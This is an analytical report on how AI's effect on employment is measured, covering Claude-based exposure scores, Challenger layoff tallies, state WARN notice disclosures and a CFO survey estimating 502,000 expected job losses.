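A use counts as automated if the person hands the task to Claude instead of working through it with Claude. All uses through the API, which lets a company's software call Claude directly, count as automated. Suppose a task appears in 300 work conversations, 120 of them automated, and in 100 API records. Then 220 of the 400 uses, or 55 percent, are automated, and the task scores 0.775. Massenkoff and McCrory then averaged the task scores for each occupation, weighting each score by the estimated time workers spend on that task.

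The results are much lower than the 2023 scores. In computer and mathematical occupations, LLMs could speed up 94 percent of the work according to the 2023 scores, while observed exposure is 33 percent. Computer programmers score highest of all occupations, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers score 67 percent. About 30 percent of US workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, are in occupations that score zero.

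Observed exposure has the advantage of using records of what people did with AI instead of guesses about what it could do, but the threshold of 100 uses makes the scores easy to misread. A task scores zero with 99 uses and at least 0.5 with 100. Above the threshold, the number of uses makes no difference, so a task can get full credit even if very few of the people who do it have ever tried Claude. The 75 percent for programmers means that most of their work consists of tasks that show up in Claude's records. It does not mean that Claude does 75 percent of the programming in the United States or that 75 percent of programmers could lose their jobs.

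The measure also depends on the 2023 study. If that study's raters decided that an LLM could not speed up a task, the task's observed exposure is zero no matter how many people now use Claude for it. So far this has probably made little difference, since such tasks account for only 3 percent of Claude use. It could matter more as AI improves, because the raters were judging a chatbot that could read no more than 2,000 words at a time and had no information about recent events. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest updating the ratings. Because observed exposure uses the old ratings, it is also not an independent check on the 2023 scores.

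The largest gap in the data is AI use outside Claude. An office that uses ChatGPT, or a law firm that subscribes to a specialized legal service, adds nothing to the scores. The 2023 study gave full credit to authorizing drug refills and providing prescription information to pharmacies, yet Massenkoff and McCrory found no sign of anyone using Claude for this. Perhaps no one uses AI for it because of legal restrictions, or perhaps pharmacies use other software, but the result would be zero either way. Claude is also especially popular for coding, which helps explain why programmers come first.

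### What the scores are good for

The simplest defense of exposure scores is that their makers never meant them to count lost jobs. Eloundou and colleagues wrote that technical feasibility does not guarantee automation, and Mouchel and colleagues warn that the main ethical risk of an exposure index is that people will read it as a forecast of displacement. On this view, the mistake is to add up the workers who score above a cut-off and report the total in a headline beside a count of layoffs.

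Exposure scores can be useful without any such total. An economist comparing more exposed workers with less exposed ones only needs occupations in roughly the right order, so it doesn't matter much whether a job scores 0.4 or 0.6.

There is good evidence that the ranking of jobs is more stable than their scores. In Henseke and colleagues' study, the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending on which of nine models rated them. But the correlations between the models' rankings were between 0.74 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers used the same model but raised the time saving required from 25 to 50 percent, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 percent, while the ranking stayed nearly the same.

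Similarly, the fitted version of Mouchel and colleagues' index and the 2023 scores put occupations in much the same order when δ is 0.5 or higher, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The correlation drops to 0.54 when δ is 0, so even the order depends partly on the choice of δ.

These results are hard to reconcile with Yin and colleagues' finding that rankings barely correlate. The instructions may explain part of the difference. Yin and colleagues used the 2023 instructions, which require a model to choose one label for each task. Henseke and colleagues let the models split their answer between several labels, for example 60 percent E1 and 40 percent E2. When they tried the 2023 format, the ranking agreed poorly even with the same model's other ratings and was worse at predicting who used AI.

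*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* supports this explanation. It uses different instructions, under which tasks are rated by how feasible it would be to train AI on them through reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error. Two models from other developers gave occupation scores that each correlated at about 0.97 with those of the study's main model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The three models' average scores were also close, at 29, 29 and 33 out of 100. Large disagreements between models are therefore not inevitable, and much of the instability that Yin and colleagues found may come from the 2023 instructions.

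A ranking that is stable overall can still be misleading about a particular job. Court reporters scored less than a quarter as high on one index as on another, though the two indexes mostly agree on the order of occupations. In Henseke and colleagues' list of 78 occupational groups, media professionals ranged from 1st to 15th depending on the model. The bottom of the list was steadier, and every model placed the three lowest groups, all in manual work, in the bottom eight. Someone choosing a career can probably rely on the scores to distinguish office work from construction, but not one office job from another.

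Agreement between models does not prove that they are right either. They were probably all trained on the same articles about which jobs AI threatens, so they could make the same mistakes. Henseke and colleagues note that comparing models cannot reveal an error they all share.

*Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* makes a related criticism, arguing that the 2023 scores largely capture how much of a job is mental work rather than its exposure to AI. If so, anything else that hurts office jobs, such as higher interest rates or the end of a hiring boom, would also show up as job losses in the occupations "most exposed to AI".

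## Layoff announcements that blame AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that employers announce, while exposure scores rate what AI could do, whether or not any employer has acted on it. From January to November 2026, employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the 692,510 cuts they announced, or about 21 percent, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The count is a tally rather than an estimate, but it relies on the reason each employer chose to give.

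### How Challenger makes the count

Employers pay Challenger, an outplacement firm, to help the people they lay off find new work. The firm also publishes a monthly tally of job cuts, with tables going back to 1989.

A cut enters the tally when an employer announces it, not when a worker leaves. The tally also includes people who take early retirement or other special offers to leave rather than being laid off, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026).

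CME Group (2026), an exchange operator that publishes summaries of economic data, writes that Challenger's tally draws on mass layoff data from state labor departments. The tally must also use companies' own statements, because Challenger assigns each cut to the location of the layoff or of the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement.

CME Group also advises caution in reading the figures. Challenger's tally does not separate cuts planned for next month from cuts planned for years ahead, or layoffs from attrition. It leaves out jobs that employers eliminate in small batches over a longer period, and Challenger does not seasonally adjust it.

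Challenger lists each cut under a single reason. The figures for the 24 reasons in its May 2026 report add up to 397,755, the total number of cuts announced that year through May. But the reasons overlap. Suppose an insurer's revenue falls, so it saves money by closing a call center with 500 employees and having a chatbot take the calls. Those 500 cuts would fit under "Demand Downturn", "Cost-Cutting", "Closing" or "Artificial Intelligence". The monthly reports give no rule for choosing between them, and Challenger counts all 500 under whichever reason it picks.

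Challenger began tracking AI as a separate reason for layoffs in 2023. It also has a category for technological updates, and the distinction between the two is unclear. Challenger called that category "Technological Update (possibly AI)" in 2025, but by May 2026 it had changed the name to "Technological Update (automation)".

Through July 2025, technological updates accounted for 20,219 job cuts and AI for 10,375, according to Fortune (2025). Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) gives full-year totals of 20,219 and 54,836. Oddly, technological updates gained no cuts in the last five months of the year, while AI gained more than 44,000. Employers may have started saying "AI" where they used to say "automation", or Challenger may have begun to classify similar statements differently.

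Either way, some of the growth in AI cuts probably comes from labeling. Blumenfeld gives 112,713 AI cuts for January to July 2026, nearly eleven times the figure for the same months of 2025. If technological updates are added to the 2025 figure, the increase is less than fourfold. (Adding them for 2026 would make little difference, since there were only 1,353 through May.)

### Large swings from month to month

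Employers blamed AI for 17,375 job cuts in the first nine months of 2025, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). They blamed it for another 31,039 in October, Carrier Management (2025) reported. Blumenfeld recorded 6,280 more in November, which brought the total to 54,694. Employers attributed 142 cuts to AI in December.

The figures for 2026 have varied just as much. The table's figures for January to March, June, and August to September come from subtracting published monthly figures from Challenger's running totals.

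| 2026 | Cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 27,645 | 13% |
| April | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33% |
| August and September | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

The cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2026 add up to 142,393. This total is consistent with Challenger's earlier reports, which counted 71,825 such cuts from 2023 through 2025. The two figures sum to 214,218, the running total that Human Resources Director reports.

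April, May and November account for 57 percent of the year's job cuts attributed to AI. The monthly total fell by almost 90 percent between July and October, though AI did not become less useful, so the swings must have more to do with when companies make announcements than with what the technology can do.

A fairly small number of companies also drives the count. In October 2025, employers announced 153,074 job cuts for all reasons, the most for any October since 2003. Nearly 450 companies announced these cuts, according to Axios' *October layoffs hit 22-year high as labor market wobbles, Challenger says* (2025), an average of about 340 each. One very large layoff plan can include more cuts than dozens of ordinary ones combined. Telecommunications companies, for example, announced 15,139 cuts in November, mostly because of Verizon, and 176 in December.

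### Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030

Something similar seems to have happened in November 2026, when Procter & Gamble (P&G) announced a plan to shrink its product supply workforce by 2030 and named AI among its reasons. *Procter & Gamble to cut 20 to 30 percent of product supply* (2026), published by the World Socialist Web Site, which is openly hostile to the plan, describes an expansion of "unattended operations", in which P&G would automate production shifts and link them to increasingly automated supply chains.

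Challenger breaks down its public figures by industry and state but not by company, though P&G's plan seems to be visible in both breakdowns. Blumenfeld reports that consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, 14,503 more than a year earlier. Employers in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, announced 15,790, an increase of 14,410. The two increases are almost equal, which suggests that Challenger recorded roughly 14,000 P&G cuts in one month and assigned them all to Ohio.

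This is an inference. *More Than 7,600 Workers Hit by Pre-Thanksgiving Layoff Announcements* (Puri, 2026) instead puts P&G's planned cuts at 7,000, though that figure may belong to an earlier P&G plan. If Challenger used 7,000, then other consumer products companies and other Ohio employers must both have announced far more cuts than they had a year before. That is possible, but a single large entry is a simpler explanation.

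Challenger probably counted P&G's plan under AI. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November and technology companies announced 6,949. Even if all of those were attributed to AI, more than 8,300 of the month's 20,992 AI cuts must have come from other industries, and it is hard to see where most of them came from without P&G. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, also said that consumer products makers and insurers set November's AI cuts apart.

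If P&G's plan accounts for about 14,000 AI cuts, all other employers together announced about 7,000 in November. Spread over the four years to the end of 2030, P&G's cuts would average about 300 a month. P&G could make many of them by not replacing people who retire, and some of the jobs may be outside the United States, since it has factories in other countries.

Challenger reasonably records a plan when a company announces it, because an early sign of what employers intend is useful. But it is a mistake to read the figure as a count of people who lost their jobs in November. CME Group makes a similar mistake when it calls the tally "basically a rehash" of the government's weekly count of new claims for unemployment benefits. Those claims fell when announced cuts rose by 71 percent in November. 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) reports that they had reached 181,000,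 the lowest since 1969.

### Testing for "AI washing"

AI washing means blaming AI for job cuts that have other causes. Oxford Economics suspected in January 2026 that companies may do this to please investors or hide past over-hiring.

The over-hiring explanation is especially plausible in technology. Andy Challenger has attributed the industry's job losses to a rapid shift to AI "coupled with over-hiring over the last decade". Technology was the main industry blaming AI for its cuts in May 2026, and it has announced more cuts this year than any other industry. The companies most likely to have good uses for AI thus also had the most reason to shrink without it, so readers can't tell from an employer's statement, even an honest one, how much of a layoff was due to AI and how much to over-hiring.

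Oxford Economics argued that AI was not replacing workers on a large scale, partly because employers blamed it for only about 4.5 percent of the cuts they announced in the first 11 months of 2025. They blamed market and economic conditions for more than four times as many. That argument is now much weaker, because AI's share for 2026 is 21 percent. The share rose partly because the total fell. The 2025 total included 293,753 cuts that Challenger attributed to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government. But even without those cuts, AI's share in 2025 was only about 6 percent, so it has more than tripled.

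The second piece of evidence was a recent slowdown in productivity growth, Lichtenberg reports. But productivity figures can't test the layoff announcements. If AI took over all the work behind the 142,393 cuts and output stayed the same, output per worker would rise by only about 0.09 percent, far too little to notice in national statistics.

Other economy-wide evidence has the same limitation. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market data firm Lightcast, rejects the idea that AI is replacing workers en masse, saying "we are not seeing that in the labor data" (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). She may well be right, but 112,713 cuts over seven months would be too few to look like mass replacement in that data, even if AI had caused every one.

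Challenger's totals allow a rough test of AI washing. If companies are mostly relabeling cuts they would have made anyway, cuts attributed to AI should rise while the overall total stays about the same. If AI is causing additional cuts, the total should rise too, as long as nothing else changes. The federal cuts make 2025 a poor year for comparison, so 2024 is a better choice. Employers attributed 16,989 cuts to AI in 2023 and 2024 combined, so the figure for 2024 alone can be no higher than that.

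| January to November | All announced cuts | Blamed on AI | All other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 722,566 | at most 16,989 | at least 705,577 |
| 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 550,117 |

Cuts blamed on AI rose by at least 125,000, but total cuts fell by about 30,000. Cuts for all other reasons fell by at least 22 percent.

Relabeling would produce this pattern. It could also arise if AI caused real cuts at a time when companies had fewer other reasons to lay people off, and the very low number of unemployment claims gives that explanation some support. Both explanations may be partly true, and the totals aren't enough to tell them apart. But the totals don't fit the idea that AI has added a wave of announced layoffs to the usual number.

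A better test would be to follow the companies that blamed AI. Researchers could check whether each company was already using AI for the work it said AI would do, and whether it later hired people for the same jobs, perhaps under different titles or in another country. They would also need to compare these companies with similar ones that cut staff without mentioning AI. If both groups had used AI and recently over-hired to the same extent, the companies' explanation would be of little use in working out why the jobs disappeared.

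### Does the money go to AI?

Andy Challenger seems to be arguing that AI is taking the money that used to pay for laid-off employees, whether or not it can do their work. According to CME Group's (2026) summary of the April report, he said that regardless of whether AI is replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is".

Suppose a software company has 1,000 employees, each costing $200,000 a year. It decides to spend $30 million a year on AI and lays off 150 people to pay for it. The other 850 take on some of the work of those laid off, and the company abandons the rest. The 150 might still have their jobs if the company had not wanted to buy AI.

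The argument depends on that "might". The company could have borrowed the $30 million or accepted a lower profit. If its sales were falling, it might have laid off the same 150 people and kept the money. Even its accounts wouldn't show whether the AI spending caused the layoffs, because any company that cuts its payroll and spends more on AI will appear to have moved money from one to the other, whatever its reasons. The evidence would be more convincing if companies that increased their AI spending cut more jobs than similar companies that didn't, including jobs that AI can't do.

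Challenger's tally can't provide this evidence because it has only one category for AI. In a statement quoted by HR Dive (2026), Andy Challenger said that technology companies were "automating roles, and reallocating budgets toward new capabilities". The tally counts both of these reasons for cutting a job under AI.

The budget argument fits what is known about the technology industry fairly well. In May 2026, technology companies announced 38,242 job cuts but also plans to hire 11,250 people, more than any other industry. They may be moving money from some kinds of work to others, or they may be replacing expensive employees with cheaper ones. The argument fits P&G less well, because P&G plans to run its factories with fewer people and have machines do the work instead.

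A company has little reason to rehire a factory worker whose job a machine now does, but a company that cut jobs to pay for AI could reverse the decision if the investment disappointed or its revenue grew. So if the budget argument is right, companies that later spend less on AI should rehire some of those people or hire others like them. Until someone checks, the argument is a plausible explanation for some of the cuts in technology, but it doesn't justify treating all 142,393 cuts as work that AI has taken over.

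### What the count misses

The tally can also be too low because it omits jobs that companies quietly leave empty when people quit. It counts attrition only if a company announces it as part of a plan, as P&G may have done. If the invented firm with 1,000 employees never announced its 20 layoffs and 30 unfilled posts, Challenger would record none of them.

Hiring freezes are even harder to detect. Challenger publishes a separate tally of hiring plans, but it counts only jobs that companies announce, and a company that decides not to advertise for a junior analyst this year has nothing to announce. The tally reached 678,188 for January to November 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. About 72 percent of those jobs are seasonal, so the increase doesn't rule out hiring freezes.

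The tally also leaves out most small employers. If 10,000 accounting practices each decided they could manage with one fewer bookkeeper, 10,000 jobs would be lost, about half as many as the AI cuts announced in November. Few if any of these losses would appear in the tally, because a small practice doesn't issue a press release when it lets one person go.

Some employers may also avoid mentioning AI. Investors may like to hear about it, but customers and the remaining staff may not, and a company can call almost any layoff a restructuring. No employer has cited AI in the layoff notices that New York State requires. This could mean that employers avoid the subject on official forms or that they exaggerate AI's role in public.

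Warehousing shows how layoff counts can miss automation's role. Warehousing companies announced 95,317 cuts in 2025, and Challenger named automation as one of the pressures on them, along with supply chains and changes in consumer behavior. Yet employers in all industries combined attributed only 75,055 cuts to AI or technological updates that year, so at least 20,000 of the warehousing cuts must have been recorded under other reasons. Automation may have contributed to those cuts too, but the count would not show this because it records only one reason per cut.

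The tally limits how many AI cuts vague language could be hiding. From January to May 2026, employers attributed 52,249 cuts to restructuring and 32,659 to cost-cutting, and gave no reason for 1,607. These total 86,515, almost the same as the 87,714 cuts blamed on AI in those months. If AI caused all 86,515, the true figure would be about twice the published one. If AI caused every cut that employers announced from January to November, the total would be 692,510, less than five times the published figure. Any larger undercount would have to come from jobs that disappeared without an announcement.

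## Layoff notices required by law

Employers choose what to put in a layoff announcement, but the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws also require them to notify the government of many large layoffs. Since March 2025, New York's WARN form has included a question about technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none reported that AI or any other automation had contributed to its layoffs.

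WARN notices avoid some of the problems with Challenger's tally. An employer files a notice for a particular site, usually two or three months before the layoffs begin, and gives the start date and the number of workers affected. P&G's plan to shrink its workforce by 2030 would not need a notice until the company scheduled a large enough layoff at one of its sites. Employers also have a reason to comply. According to the California Senate committee analysis *SB 951* (2026), a California employer that fails to give notice can owe its workers back pay, and the state can fine it up to $500 a day.

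### Which layoffs need a notice

The federal law applies to employers with at least 100 employees and New York's to those with at least 50, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025), an article from an association of human resources professionals. The table shows the main thresholds for mass layoffs. The New York figures come from two lawyers, Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, and the California ones from the text of the state's law. (Closures and relocations have separate rules.)

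| | Federal | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of employer | 100 or more employees | 50 or more employees | 75 or more people at the site |
| Smallest layoff that needs a notice | 50 workers at one site | 25 workers if they are at least 33% of the site, otherwise 250 | 50 workers at one site |
| Days of notice | 60 | 90 | 60 |

The invented firm with 1,000 employees laid off 20 people, so it would not have to file a notice under any of these laws. If all its employees worked at one site, it could lay off 249 of them in a month in New York, or 49 in California, without reaching the state's threshold.

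A rough calculation suggests that WARN notices leave out the great majority of layoffs. New York has about 6 percent of US jobs. If its employers dismiss people at the national rate, they lay off or fire about 96,000 a month, or 1.3 million over the 14 months in which those 160 companies filed. If each company laid off 500 people, which is probably too high, the notices would cover 80,000 workers, or about 6 percent of the 1.3 million. The notices would cover a somewhat higher share of layoffs alone, because the 1.3 million includes people fired for poor work.

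The notices also miss jobs that disappear without a layoff. An employer that uses AI to hire fewer people or to avoid replacing those who leave may never have to file one, as a legal analysis from Thomson Reuters (2026) points out.

### The New York checkbox

In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul told New York's labor department to collect information on layoffs due to AI, and the department added the question two months later. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" played a part in the layoffs. Those who tick it specify on a second screen whether the technology was AI or something else, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose When Layoffs Are Due to AI*.

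The first box therefore covers much more than AI. A supermarket that replaced cashiers with self-checkout machines ought to tick it. But *New York WARN Act* (National Law Review, 2026), a law firm's review of the first year of filings, found that no company had ticked even this box. The review counts companies, not workers. If each company laid off at least 25 people, the smallest number that normally requires a notice, the filings cover at least 4,000 workers.

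In December 2026, *Newsweek* again reported that no notice had cited AI. The article, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), describes this as the result for "the year since New York made the change", but almost 21 months had passed by then. It may be repeating the finding from May. If so, the finding leaves out more than six months of filings, including those from November, when employers nationwide blamed AI for nearly 21,000 announced cuts.

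The state publishes WARN notices on an online dashboard, but the entries can be uninformative. Money Tracker Daily's *Weil, Gotshal & Manges Layoffs in New York* (2026), which copies data from the dashboard, lists the closure of a law firm's Manhattan site with 731 workers and gives the reason as "Other". The copied table has no column for the technology question, so readers can't use it to check the zero.

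### How surprising is the zero?

Suppose that 5 percent of companies with large layoffs would tick the box if they answered honestly, and that their answers are independent. The chance that none of 160 companies would tick it is 0.95 to the power of 160, or about 0.03 percent. If only 2 percent would tick it, the chance is about 4 percent, and if 1 percent would, it is 20 percent. Zero ticks among 160 companies is therefore unlikely if companies answer honestly and technology contributes to more than about one large layoff in 50.

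That can be consistent with Challenger's tally, in which AI accounts for 21 percent of the cuts announced in 2026. The 21 percent is a share of jobs, and a few very large plans account for many of them, so the share of companies that blame AI could be far smaller. AI's share of job cuts was also far lower in 2025, which makes up most of the period the New York filings cover. With so few companies, New York could plausibly have had only two or three layoffs, or none, that employers would have publicly blamed on AI.

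### Why nobody ticked the box

The simplest explanation is that AI has caused few large layoffs in New York. Employers gave other reasons in their notices, such as economic conditions, bankruptcy, the sale of the business, relocation or the end of a contract. These reasons are common enough that there is no need to assume companies were hiding something.

AI could still have contributed to layoffs reported under some of these reasons. For example, a call center that uses no AI might lay off 200 people because its largest client switched to a chatbot. The call center could truthfully report that it lost a contract, and its managers might not even know why the client left.

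The question is also vague. Gutstein and Uddin describe it as whether the job losses are "related to" technology, TheWrap as whether they are "due to" it, and the law firm's review as whether technology "contributed". An employer whose sales fell while it was automating its back office might answer yes to one version and no to another. Employers may also disagree about whether they have to answer. Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox mandatory, but the law firm notes that lawmakers never added the question to the WARN statute.

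Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs Guardian HR, told *Newsweek* that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Shawn Matthew Clark of the law firm Littler had earlier noted in SHRM's *Proposed AI Disclosure Under New York's WARN Act* that the governor's proposal did not explain how employers should present the information or how the state would use it.

Vagueness alone doesn't explain this well, though. Confused employers should make mistakes in both directions, and "technological innovation" is broad enough that a cautious employer might tick the box for a new ordering system. If all the unsure employers left it blank, they probably had a reason to prefer that answer.

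One reason to leave the box blank is to avoid bad publicity. Sarah Rodehorst, chief executive of the human resources software company Onwards HR, told Bloomberg that blaming AI for a layoff carries "real reputational risk," as quoted in the company's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Employers may also have left it blank for fear of new obligations. The governor's original proposal would have required companies that laid people off because of AI to give them access to training and other support.

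This could explain why an employer might mention AI to investors but not to the state, which doesn't reward automation. The company could be honest with both, because an executive can believe that AI will let the business run with fewer people without thinking that it replaced the workers named in a notice.

The state would also have difficulty catching a wrong answer. An official would need to know how the company divided its work before and after the layoffs, and what it would have done without the technology. The latter is the counterfactual problem again, and even the company may not know the answer.

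The best test would be to find companies that publicly blamed AI for layoffs but left the box blank on their New York notices for the same layoffs. Neither Giella nor the law firm's review names such a company. Researchers would have to match the layoffs carefully, since a bank could blame AI for nationwide cuts while closing a New York office for some other reason.

The count of zero is decent evidence that employers rarely see technology as an obvious cause of large layoffs in New York, or at least that they rarely admit it. AI could still have caused some of those layoffs, and the count doesn't cover the much larger number of job losses that don't require a notice.

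### What Connecticut and California will count

Connecticut and California have since put questions about AI into law. Connecticut's governor signed Public Act 26-15 on May 27, 2026 (Boudjalis, *Connecticut's New AI Law*). Since October 1, employers that file a federal WARN notice there have had to tell the state if the job cuts are "related to the employer's use of artificial intelligence or another technological change" (Law and the Workplace, *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*, 2026). The rule covers only federal notices, so the higher federal thresholds apply.

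California's governor signed Senate Bill 951 on September 30, 2026. The law applies to layoffs, relocations and closures "caused in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automated technology "replacing or automating employment positions", according to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026).

These differences in wording could change the count considerably. Suppose an employer with 150 people at one site lays off 60 of them, enough to require a notice in all three states. The table shows how each state's wording would plausibly apply, though courts or officials might read it differently.

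| Reason for the layoffs | New York | Connecticut | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over the work of claims clerks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robots without AI take over factory work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The company cuts staff to pay for AI | Unclear | Probably | Probably not |
| A client replaces the company's call center with a chatbot | Unclear | Probably not | Unclear |
| Sales fall, and AI helps the company manage with fewer people | Probably | Probably | Only if AI is a substantial cause |

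Connecticut's phrase "related to" is the loosest of the three descriptions of cause, so it could cover a company that moves money from salaries to AI. But Connecticut's wording also refers to "the employer's use", which seems to exclude the call center. California's wording requires technology to replace or automate the jobs, which is closer to displacement as economists use the term. The law doesn't define "substantial part", so employers will have to decide whether AI contributed enough to the layoffs to qualify.

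Layoffs caused by robots would count in New York, Connecticut and California, so the total number of disclosures would not be a figure for AI alone. New York employers must specify the technology, and California employers must state the type of AI or other technology. Connecticut's disclosure covers AI and "another technological change" together, so a yes there doesn't necessarily mean that AI was involved.

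California employers must also report how many of the layoffs are substantially due to AI, in which occupations and locations, and which parts of the work AI will take over. If AI accounted for 20 of 60 layoffs, the California notice should say 20, while a tick on the New York form would apply to the whole notice. The California notice must state at the top that it is for a "technology displacement", and the state's Employment Development Department must publish a statewide summary every quarter.

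With this much detail, California could produce the first useful official count of layoffs that employers attribute to AI. But employers may still be reluctant to report them. They have to provide the extra information only if they decide that technology was a substantial cause, and a longer form gives them another reason to decide that it wasn't. The law does not change the existing penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, and it sets no separate fine for filing a notice on time but leaving out AI. If California also reports almost no cases, vague wording will be a weaker explanation than in New York, but reluctance will still be a possible one.

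SB 951 seems more likely to take effect on January 1, 2027 than in July 2027, the date Giella gives. Its text sets no date, and most California laws take effect on January 1 of the year after the governor signs them. The July date may belong to SB 947, a law on automated firing decisions that the governor signed the same day. That law takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026).

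An earlier version of SB 951, from June 2026, covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by AI or automation, Thomson Reuters reported. Almost any employer could have avoided that definition by citing another cause, such as weak sales, so the final wording should cover more layoffs.

But earlier versions of the bill would also have made employers notify the state when they stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). Lawmakers removed that requirement, which might have revealed more than the layoff notices will. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that business groups objected to the bill as a whole, and that the California Chamber of Commerce cited compliance costs and possible penalties.

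The final law instead requires the Employment Development Department to report on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028. It defines a "technological cessation in hiring" as the permanent end of hiring for a position because of AI or other automation, even if the people already in that position keep their jobs. The report may recommend that employers give public notice of such decisions. Those notices would not cover a company that cut its hiring of junior analysts from 30 a year to five, because it is still hiring for the position.

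## Asking executives: the survey behind 502,000 expected job losses

The figure of 502,000 comes from a survey in which several hundred US finance executives said, at the end of 2025, how they expected AI to change employment at their own companies over the next 12 months. Their answers imply a net loss of just under 0.4 percent of private-sector jobs. Layoff announcements and WARN notices record what employers tell the public or the government, whereas a survey can ask employers in private and also cover jobs they leave empty without telling anyone.

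Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) presented the estimate in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, published in March and revised in May. They work at Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. These three institutions run the CFO Survey, which questions chief financial officers (CFOs) and other senior finance executives every quarter.

### What the executives answered

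The March version used 603 responses from the CFO Survey's regular panel and 145 from other finance executives, whom the researchers reached through a professional association, the Nasdaq stock exchange and Duke's alumni network. In the revision, Baslandze and colleagues report 602 and 132, or 734 in total. The estimates of job losses barely changed, both overall and for each sector, so the calculation probably never included the 14 missing responses.

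The median company had 118 employees, and about 160 companies had at least 500. The response rate was roughly 24 percent for the whole panel and 45 percent for members who had taken part at least once in 2024 or 2025.

In the questionnaire, which Baslandze and colleagues print in an online appendix, executives said how they expected "your firm's use of AI to affect" total employment and other outcomes over the next 12 months. Instead of entering a number, they chose "little to no change", one of three bands for an increase, or one of three for a decrease. The researchers then converted each answer into a percentage.

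| Answer | Value used in the calculation |
|---|---|
| Little to no change | 0% |
| Up or down 1 to 5% | 3% |
| Up or down 5.1 to 10% | About 7.5% |
| Up or down more than 10% | 15% |
| Unsure or not applicable | Left out |

The final estimate, a decline of 0.37 percent, is smaller than the smallest cut an executive could report. If a company with 50,000 employees planned to cut 400 jobs, or 0.8 percent, because of AI, its CFO would probably have chosen "little to no change", and the calculation would record no loss.

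The bands can also make the estimate too high. Suppose the whole decline came from companies that chose the band from 1 to 5 percent. Counting each company's cut as 3 percent, these companies would have to employ about 12.3 percent of private sector workers to produce the overall decline of 0.37 percent. The national loss would be about 167,000 jobs if each planned to cut 1 percent of its jobs, and about 836,000 if each planned to cut 5 percent. Baslandze and colleagues tested how much the choice of values within the bands affected their productivity results, but they report no such test for the number of jobs.

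### From 0.37 percent to 502,000 jobs

The average company in the sample expected AI to reduce its employment by only about 0.1 percent. The national figure is larger because the researchers gave some companies more weight than others.

The researchers sorted companies into four broad sectors and three size classes: 1 to 99 employees, 100 to 499, and 500 or more. They then weighted the answers so that each combination of sector and size made up the same share of companies as in US Census data. If small retailers made up 5 percent of the sample but 10 percent of US companies, each small retailer's answer would count double. Finally, they multiplied each company's weight by its number of employees in 2024.

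The last step matters because, on average, large companies expect cuts and small ones expect slight gains. For example, if one company with 10,000 employees expects a cut of 0.70 percent and ten companies with 100 employees each expect a gain of 0.08 percent (the survey's averages for large and small companies), the simple average of the 11 answers is a gain of about 0.01 percent. But the large company would lose 70 jobs and the small ones would gain less than one between them, so combined employment would fall by about 0.63 percent.

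This explains how the same data can support two very different descriptions. *How Might AI Change the Workplace?*, a summary by Baslandze and colleagues for the Atlanta Fed's website, says that firms have not cut headcounts because of AI, "nor do they plan to decrease them in the near term". That fairly describes the typical company in the sample, but it would surprise a reader who had just seen the estimate of half a million expected job losses.

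The researchers applied each sector's percentage to its employment in official payroll data. The table combines figures from the two versions of the paper. The employment column is the job losses divided by the percentages.

| Sector | Employment | Expected effect of AI | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities | 22.3 million | −0.259% | −57,665 |
| Lower-skill services, such as retail and transport | 51.4 million | −0.12% | −61,638 |
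| Higher-skill services, such as health care and consulting | 52.8 million | −0.514% | −271,290 |
| Finance | 9.2 million | −1.204% | −111,243 |
| Total | 135.6 million | −0.370% | −501,836 |

The total of 135.6 million jobs is lower than the country's 159.2 million payroll jobs mainly because the survey leaves out government. Finance has less than 7 percent of the jobs in the table but 22 percent of the expected losses.

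The 502,000 figure includes attrition as well as layoffs. It is net of job gains at other companies, so the gross loss must be larger.

### How precise is the figure?

Because the percentage is applied to 135.6 million jobs, small changes in it make a big difference. A shift of 0.2 percentage points is about 271,000 jobs.

| Expected decline | Jobs lost |
|---|---|
| 0.17% | 231,000 |
| 0.37% | 502,000 |
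| 0.57% | 773,000 |

A shift of that size is slightly more than the survey's margin of error. The May revision gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 262,279 to 741,394 lost jobs, which implies a standard error of about 122,000. The March version gave a much wider interval, from 78,000 to 925,000.

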